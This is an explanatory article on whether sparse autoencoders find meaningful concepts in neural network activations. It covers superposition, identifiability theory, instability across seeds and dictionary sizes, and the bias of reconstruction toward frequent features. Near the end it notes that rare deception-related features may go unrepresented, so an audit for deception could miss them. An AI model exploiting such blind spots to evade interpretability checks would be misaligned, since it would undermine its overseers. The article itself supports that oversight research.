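# Does unsupervised feature learning find meaningful concepts in neural networks?

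## What a feature is and how an autoencoder looks for one

Unsupervised feature learning is a family of methods for finding recurring patterns in unlabelled data. Since 2023, researchers have widely applied it to the numbers that a trained neural network, such as a language model, computes internally. Engineers write the procedure by which a network learns but not the rules it ends up following, and its internal numbers are unlabelled. Interpretability researchers want an algorithm to sort those numbers into parts that a person can recognise (such as "this text is in Korean" or "this sentence is flattery") and that the network relies on. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, and most of the evidence on whether unsupervised learning finds meaningful concepts comes from studies of it.

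### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called the *activation*. Each position in the list is a *neuron*, and the number there is how strongly the neuron fires. A list of *n* numbers also describes an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions, and a *direction* is an arrow of length one in that space. The dot product, which multiplies two lists position by position and adds up the results, measures how far an activation points along a direction. Each neuron is also a direction, which runs along one of the axes.

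A *concept* is a category or property that a person can name and recognise in inputs, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. Some authors use the word more widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also counts reusable units of information that people have no words for.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, but this is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding network may have learned before chemists discovered it. The third, which they tentatively adopted, counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably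 devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a structure in activation space whose activity predicts the concept and also has a causal effect on how the network expresses it. The choice of definition matters because a method can easily find structures that predict a concept without having that causal effect.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

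The obvious way to interpret a neural network is to record what each of its neurons responds to, but this works only for some neurons. Many neurons in the early layers of image classifiers respond only to curves. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so someone who sees it fire learns very little about the input.

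So researchers turned from neurons to directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a network represents a feature as a direction, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". This works without a single neuron for royalty or gender. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. The weak version has good support, since simple classifiers can detect many concepts from an activation and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour. There are a growing number of counterexamples to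 the strong version, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

If features are directions, they need not line up with individual neurons. The main channel through a language model, known as the residual stream, has no preferred axes, so there is no reason to expect features to align with them. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the network computes. Other layers apply a function to each neuron separately, which gives the axes a special role, but these layers also contain polysemantic neurons. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

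A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the features' directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present makes others look slightly present too, which is called interference. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom appear together and interference does little harm.

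Elhage and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in a tiny network, which they trained to compress five synthetic features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important in directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions required a nonlinear step, the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and so filters out small interference. In a companion experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, a purely linear network stored only the five most important features, however sparse the data.

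This shows that superposition can happen. The same researchers wrote that it was very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, because they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three options to choose from, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always has two options, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and in 2026 some researchers began to argue that single neurons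 are easier to interpret than the hypothesis implies.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Suppose the hypothesis is right and an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. The researcher doesn't know which directions are on the list or which ones a given activation uses. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network trained on a large sample of activations to learn both.

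The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a template. The encoder takes the dot product of each template with the activation, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero. The output $z$ has one number for each unit of the autoencoder, called a *latent*, and there are normally many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained versions with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Most entries of $z$ should be zero, so people call it a sparse code.

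The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds these up in the amounts that $z$ specifies. The full set of columns is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Penalising the number of active latents would be preferable, but that number does not change when a weight changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making $z$ sparser, by shrinking every value in $z$ and lengthening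 the columns to match.

This procedure uses no labels and no information about meaning or about what the network later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues see the last omission as an advantage because a latent's effects on the network's output, which training ignores, can then serve as an independent check.

The penalty distinguishes between codes that rebuild an activation equally well. For example, take three directions $d_1, d_2, d_3$ of length one in a two-dimensional space, 120 degrees apart, so that $d_1+d_2+d_3=0$. If the activation is $2d_1$, the code $(2, 0, 0)$ rebuilds it exactly. So does $(3, 1, 1)$, because adding equal amounts of all three directions changes nothing. The same is true of $(2+c,\,c,\,c)$ for any $c \geq 0$. The squared error is zero for all of these codes, but the penalty is $(2+3c)\lambda$, which is smallest when $c$ is zero. It is $2\lambda$ for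 the first code and $5\lambda$ for the second.

An encoder can find the sparse code in one step if it uses the three directions as templates and has no offset. The dot products with $2d_1$ are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0). The same encoder fails when two features are present at once. For $2d_1+d_2$, the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code misses the second feature and gives the first a value of 1.5 instead of 2. Interference again causes these errors, which is why the whole approach depends on features being sparse.

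The penalty also has a side effect. With only $d_1$ in use, the training loss for a coefficient $a$ is $(2-a)^2+\lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 2-\lambda/2$ and not at the true value of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and avoiding it is a main reason for the later versions of the autoencoder. The common ones differ in how they decide which latents may be active:

- **ReLU**: the original just described, with negative values set to zero and a penalty on the sum of the rest.
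- **TopK**: keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation and zeroes the others, with no penalty, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed.
- **BatchTopK**: applies the same budget to a whole batch of activations, so that some can use more latents than others; Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw the number range from one to more than 80.
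- **JumpReLU**: learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it untouched, with a penalty on the count of active latents; Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, get round the missing gradient with an approximation near the threshold.

Papers report two numbers for nearly every autoencoder. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines *L0* as the average number of latents active on one input. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Lowering L0 tends to lower explained variance, because a code with fewer active latents can reproduce less.

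Neither number measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reach perfect reconstruction with a single active latent by reserving one latent for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would reveal no structure. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data with known features, the type of autoencoder that explained the most variance had poor latents, and the type with the best latents reconstructed poorly.

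### Where the method came from

Minimizing squared error plus a sparsity penalty is a method older than deep learning. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied it to 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery, learning 192 patterns that could be combined to compose any patch. Nearly all the patterns were short edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field had also checked that their algorithm recovered the correct components from artificial images. The edges closely resembled what physiologists had recorded from simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which gave the result an independent check that researchers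 who study language models have no equivalent of.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used scale to find features closer to concepts than edges are. They trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. One unit in the trained network distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Other units reached 74.8% for cat faces and 76.7% for human bodies.

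The controls for the famous face result deserve as much attention as the result itself. Answering "no face" every time scores 64.8% on the same test. The best unit in the network before any training scored 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 image patches, used as a plain template, scored 74%. Training clearly helped, though the best trained unit beat the template by less than eight points. When the researchers removed the frames in which a face detector found a face and trained again, the best unit fell to 72.5%, so the unit's selectivity came from the faces in the data. Although the learning was unsupervised, the researchers used labels to identify the face unit, scoring every unit against labelled test images and keeping the best.

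Both of these projects looked for patterns in pictures. The work on language models that grew quickly from 2023, with Bricken and colleagues among the first, looks for patterns in another network's activations. By 2024, Gao and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the path from single neurons to small models to commercial ones. Studying activations is harder in one respect, because a pattern may be present in them without the network using it, whereas a pattern in photographs only has to be present.

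### Three questions about a latent

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines the quality of an autoencoder as how closely its latents match semantically meaningful features. This definition involves three questions, which are close to Bricken and colleagues' criteria for a good decomposition. The first is whether a person can understand when a latent is active. The second is whether the network uses the latent, so that changing it changes later computation in a way that fits its description. The third is whether the dictionary as a whole covers the concepts that matter.

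A latent can do well on the first question and badly on the others. Barez and colleagues describe one that fires on words starting with S. Anyone who reads a sample of the tokens it fires on will correctly label it "starts with S". But suppose a researcher sets this latent to zero, asks the model for the first letters of words, and gets the same answers as before. The latent would track a real property of the text, but the network would not need it to identify first letters. Other directions might carry the same information, or the network might never use this one. The researcher could not tell which from the list of tokens, and only an intervention would have revealed the problem.

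The same latent does not fire on the word "short". A second latent, specific to that word, fires instead and includes part of the general "starts with S" direction. This failure is called *absorption*. If no other latent detects the missed words, the dictionary has no reliable detector for "starts with S", even though it contains a latent that everyone would label that way. Reading the tokens on which the latent fires does not reveal the problem, because the missed words are not among them. Finding them requires collecting words that begin with S and checking which ones the latent misses.

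Other content may be missing from a dictionary altogether. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure, which compares the resulting damage to the model's predictions with the damage from deleting the activations. Yet the patched model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

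## Whether unlabelled activations determine a single set of features

Many different autoencoders may reconstruct a network's activations well. If quite different sets of features would account for the same activations, collecting more activations will not reveal which set the network has. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* when unlimited data would determine its parameters uniquely. Whether a network's features are identifiable depends on what one assumes about them.

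### Without assumptions there is no single answer

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general negative result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The result concerns images or other data that an unknown function generates from a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness. The learner sees only the data and must represent each factor with a separate number.

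Normally distributed factors show why this is impossible in general. If size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new factors, $u_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each mixes size with brightness. A process that started from $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotated them back and then drew the image would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no learner could tell the two processes apart. A representation that separates one pair of factors mixes the other pair.

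The problem also arises when the data do not form a round cloud. If the factors are spread evenly over a square, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate, and squeeze the results back into the square. The theorem shows that any two or more independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many alternatives in which every new factor depends on every old one. No method can therefore work for all possible data, but real data may still have structure that a method can exploit if its assumptions match that structure.

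Locatello and colleagues then checked whether popular methods had assumptions of the right kind. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images with known factors, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, which compresses an input into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds it from them. The method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also could not reliably pick out the good runs without labels, because reconstruction error and similar measures had no consistent relation to success.

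### What sparsity adds

Unlike those methods, a sparse autoencoder assumes that features add up linearly and that few of them are present at once. Together, these assumptions can break the symmetry. If two features are each absent from most inputs and rarely occur together, their activations form a cross instead of a round cloud, with nearly every nonzero point on one of two lines through the origin. Rotating the axes 45 degrees from those lines makes both coordinates nonzero for nearly all of those points. Only axes along the two lines give a sparse code.

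Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved a version of this idea for dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions. They write the data as $Y=AX$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and each row of $X$ lists one feature's strength across all the samples. They assume that each entry of $X$ is nonzero with the same small probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 5%, one feature's row is nonzero on about 5% of samples, but a mixture of two rows is nonzero on about 9.75%. The true rows are therefore the sparsest that anyone can form from the data, and any other dictionary that gives equally sparse rows must give the same ones.

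For $n$ directions, a number of samples proportional to $n\log n$ is enough to determine the features with high probability, except for their order and scale, which don't matter. Spielman and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds the features, but it needs more samples, in proportion to $n^2\log^2 n$, and an average of at most about $\sqrt n$ active features per sample.

That theorem doesn't cover superposition, which involves more features than dimensions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) covers this case. Its first condition is that two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same activation. Equivalently, among any $2k$ directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier example meet this condition for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$,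 because $2d_1=-2d_2-2d_3$ and its theorem allows negative amounts. Randomly chosen directions meet the condition with very high probability if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k\log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of features. A network in superposition can therefore meet the condition.

The second condition is that the samples are varied enough, and $k+1$ random samples of every possible combination of $k$ features are enough to meet it. That is about 665 million samples for 1,000 features with three active at a time, and more than $10^{100}$ for 16,384 features with 32 active. Hillar and Sommer expected fewer samples to be enough, but no collection of text comes close to containing every combination.

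Under these assumptions, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every activation exactly from at most $k$ latents must have the true directions, whatever algorithm produced it. The true directions are the ones that generated the data, and they need not match anything a person could name.

### Where real activations break the conditions

Real autoencoders leave some reconstruction error, and nobody knows the right values of $m$ and $k$. As Costa and Tolooshams (2026) note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, recovery theory also typically assumes independent codes and *incoherent* directions, meaning that no two directions are nearly parallel. But concepts in text are far from independent. For example, a passage about penguins is much more likely than average to mention ice.

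The extreme case is a pair of features that always occur together at the same relative strength. If both have strength $z$, their contribution is $z a_1+z a_2=z(a_1+a_2)$. One latent in the direction $a_1+a_2$ reconstructs this perfectly, whereas the true description uses two active latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives exact co-occurrence as an example of why a recovery theorem has to restrict the data.

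Hierarchies cause a subtler version of this trouble. Suppose the feature "dog" is active whenever "poodle" is. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any $\lambda\ge 0$,

$$z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}}+z_{\text{poodle}}\,a_{\text{poodle}}=(z_{\text{dog}}+\lambda z_{\text{poodle}})\,a_{\text{dog}}+z_{\text{poodle}}\,(a_{\text{poodle}}-\lambda a_{\text{dog}}).$$

Both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs, so counting active latents cannot determine $\lambda$. The data determine when the poodle latent fires but not its direction. Reading the inputs on which it fires would therefore not reveal any difference. But adding its direction to an activation to change the network's output might give quite different results depending on $\lambda$.

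### The geometry built into each design

Some assumptions are unavoidable, so it matters which ones an autoencoder makes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives them from the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. ReLU and JumpReLU latents each fire on one side of a flat boundary, so either kind can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the activations that have the concept from all those that lack it. A TopK latent must also be among the k highest-scoring latents to fire, which confines it to a set of many-sided cones. This suits concepts that differ in angle and, because every input gets the same number of latents, concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

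They tested this on artificial clusters of points in a plane, each cluster standing for one concept. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 when the latent fires on every example of a concept and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster far from the origin that a straight line could separate from the rest. They scored at most 0.5 on a cluster near the origin that no line could separate. In a second test, with five clusters whose dimensions ranged from 6 to 126, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension.

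Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, a design that activates latents according to their distance from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the plane, but it too makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts. The experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, while a real text can be in French and about cooking at once. They show that a design fails when its assumptions are false, but not how often this happens in language models.

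Reading several latents together helps, but only for some concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, proved exactly when a group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept by all firing at once. Roughly, the condition is that no example without the concept lies between examples that have it. Several latents, each with a flat boundary, can therefore enclose a cluster surrounded by other points, but no number of them can isolate a ring of points without also including any points inside it. Better training would not remove this limit, because it comes from the design itself.

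The link between encoder and decoder also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Costa and Tolooshams analysed autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions and have no offsets. They found that training pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles to each other. If two concepts often occur together and the network stores them in overlapping directions, such an autoencoder will tend to get at least one direction wrong.

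### Concepts that vary continuously

All of these designs give each latent a single direction, but some concepts vary by degree or in a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. A *manifold* is, loosely, a smooth curve or surface. In the model's activations, the days of the week lie around a loop and colours lie on a curved bowl. The network appears to use these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

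An autoencoder could represent a loop in a plane with only a few latents, all available at every point on the loop, whose values together give the position. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. The alternative is *tiling*, in which each latent covers a stretch of the loop. They trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of the model and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the types achieved capture. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold has dimensions, and the latents overlapped and partly duplicated one another. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others tracked the decade.

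Someone who looked at one of these latents might label it "years ending in 7" and never learn that the network represents time as a continuous line. The full information is spread across a group of latents. The researchers tried to find such groups without labels by fitting a statistical model of which latents fire together and which exclude one another. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not been looking for that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing the latents' directions did not reveal the groups. The researchers describe the method as an unreliable workaround until someone designs an autoencoder that treats shapes as basic units.

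### Changing only the random seed

The most direct test of uniqueness is to train the same autoencoder twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder template and its decoder direction both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

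Only 42% of latents met this standard in TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more copies were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

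Larger dictionaries and having more latents active at once lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. ReLU autoencoders with the usual sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every copy and the rarest in only one, though there were many exceptions.

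Despite these numbers, the activations may still determine a single set of features. The uniqueness theorems are about dictionaries that fit perfectly, but training can stop at any of many imperfect solutions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to this, and the benefit of longer training is consistent with their explanation. Whatever the cause, about six in ten latents in a single trained autoencoder might have been different with another seed.

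### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many latents to train. Bricken and colleagues had seen broad latents in small dictionaries split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would give a finer view of the same features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

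One experiment added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. A cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the nearest existing latent roughly separated the two cases. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had low similarity to everything in a dictionary half the size, so small dictionaries miss some features altogether. For example, one of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had nothing close to it.

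Large dictionaries have a different fault. They can combine separate features into a single latent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, could describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so the standard sparsity penalty is lower. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and strength 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for separate latents and about $1.4\lambda$ for one "blue square" latent with the value $\sqrt2$, which reconstructs the same activation.

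To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one, which had 49,152 latents. This *meta-SAE* described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

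The parts are clearly related to the whole, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The overlap between "Einstein" and "scientist" also doesn't show that the network builds the first from the second. The network might have a separate feature for Einstein that lies close to related ones.

### A theory of which features should be stable

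Peng and colleagues suggest how features can be unique in theory but unstable in practice. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list of $M$ "atomic features", and that the features' strengths vary freely enough within every combination. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ features on some inputs.

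This rules out the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes, because a single "blue square" latent cannot reproduce both a strong blue with a faint square and a faint blue with a strong square. Whether unlabelled activations determine a single set of features therefore depends largely on whether feature strengths in real networks vary independently or mostly rise and fall together.

Their second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. An autoencoder with $m$ latents, suitable sparsity and nearly optimal error will recover feature $i$ if $p_i\ge C\,T(m)$ for some constant $C$. Common features should therefore appear first and stay as the dictionary grows. The theorem requires that, for any two features, each is active without the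 other reasonably often, though a related result covers simple hierarchies.

The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained TopK dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, no more than 15% matched, which suggests that similarity between the collections alone did not cause the agreement.

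The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting should return in large enough dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary for one of the models, a latent for the prefix "a" caught 96% of the test cases starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, a separate "ab" latent had largely replaced it on these cases, and the general latent caught only 24%. With 131,072, the general latent caught 95% and the "ab" latent remained. For this prefix, the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so too strict a limit on the number of active latents may be a main cause of splitting.

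These results are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the percentages are not directly comparable. Peng and colleagues compared decoder directions without requiring the encoders to agree, and they studied embedding models, which may be tidier than the inner layers of a chatbot. Agreement also does not show that the shared directions are atomic, since two dictionaries can learn the same mixture. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to both the word "transform" and the *Transformers* films.

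### What instability leaves intact

Some of the differences between dictionaries may be harmless. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs can tile the same manifold in different but equally valid ways. Hue, for instance, is circular, and there may be no natural boundary between one latent and the next. As with the rotated Gaussian, two dictionaries could differ in every latent for hue and still span the same plane. Testing this explanation requires comparing the spaces that groups of latents span across seeds, because comparing individual latents would miss the agreement.

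Unshared latents can also correspond to real concepts. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description predicted where the latent fired. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the second dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction and responded to fragments of longer words. Tiling does not obviously explain this case, unless several latents in the second dictionary together cover such citations.

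A researcher looking for hypotheses about a network can train several autoencoders and pool the features they find. Pooling is less useful to a researcher who wants to check every feature, for example to confirm that a model has none for deceiving its users, because it may still miss some. In the experiment with nine seeds, the share of latents unique to one dictionary fell more and more slowly as dictionaries were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

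## What a reconstruction objective favours

The latents that fire most often tend to reappear when the random seed changes. This is partly because an autoencoder lowers its squared error most by representing common, large features, whether or not researchers care about them.

### The cost of leaving a feature out

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, $x=\sum_i z_i a_i$, whose directions $a_i$ have length one and are roughly at right angles. If a dictionary has no latent for feature $i$ but reproduces everything else, the reconstruction lacks $z_i a_i$ and the squared error is $z_i^2$. On average over all inputs, leaving the feature out costs

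$$p_i\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[z_i^2 \mid \text{feature } i \text{ is active}\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active. The cost is the feature's frequency times its mean squared size.

Suppose a punctuation feature is active on 5% of tokens with size 10. Leaving it out adds 0.05 × 10² = 5 to the average squared error. Leaving out a deception feature of the same size that is active on one token in a million adds only 0.0001. If there is room for one more latent, it could represent the deception feature, or it could refine the treatment of punctuation and remove 1% of the punctuation error. The refinement reduces the error by 0.05, which is 500 times as much as representing the deception feature would.

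A large enough size could make up for rarity, but the deception feature would have to be about 220 times larger than the punctuation feature for omitting either to add the same reconstruction error. These frequencies and sizes are made up, but whatever the numbers, a dictionary with room for *m* latents does best to cover the *m* features with the largest products of frequency and size. This fits the finding from artificial data that autoencoders recover frequent features first.

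### The same bias in images

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how much this matters for photographs. They used principal component analysis to rank the directions in pixel space by variance, which is also the order in which a simple linear autoencoder would choose them. They then trained a classifier on images that kept only some of these directions. With the top directions, which together explained 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier named the object correctly 45% of the time. With the bottom directions, which explained only 20%, it was right 55% of the time. (The two sets overlap slightly.)

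Nonlinear autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first and the more informative ones much later. A low reconstruction error did not guarantee a useful code. On photographs from ten classes, autoencoders with the same error produced codes that let a classifier reach from 50% to almost 90% accuracy. Adding a training signal based on labels produced the better codes and barely affected the reconstructions.

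Reconstruction and classification don't always conflict. For images without backgrounds, the best directions for reconstruction were also good for classification, even when the code was only a fifth as long as the input. Backgrounds, higher resolution and more classes all made the conflict worse. An autoencoder with enough capacity can store the information needed for both, so the bias matters most when capacity is limited.

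### What carries over to activations

A sparse autoencoder minimises the same kind of squared error, so it also gives more weight to frequent and large features. But pixel variance depends on lighting and scenery, whereas training sets the sizes of a network's features and may make a feature large because later layers rely on it. A sparse autoencoder also has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so it need not discard low-variance directions altogether. It is limited instead by its total number of latents and by how many it can use at once.

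The variance along a direction is still a poor guide to its content. Language models produce *massive activations*, which are extreme values in a few neurons at a few tokens. These values are often nearly the same whatever the text, yet they can put most of the variance in a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Their autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Normalising the activations before training, as the makers of some public dictionaries do, greatly reduces this gap.

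The dominant direction also complicates the pattern that common latents recur across seeds. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Several latents can together rebuild one direction in infinitely many ways, and each run found a different way. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, most of the top 50 latents recurred.

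### How common a concept must be to get a latent

The derivation predicts that a dictionary will lack latents for rare concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested how far this holds for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents that they had trained on its middle layer. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

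The frequency of a concept's name in the training text closely predicted whether the concept had a latent. Elements mentioned often nearly always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still fire on some inputs). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one in 12 million. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

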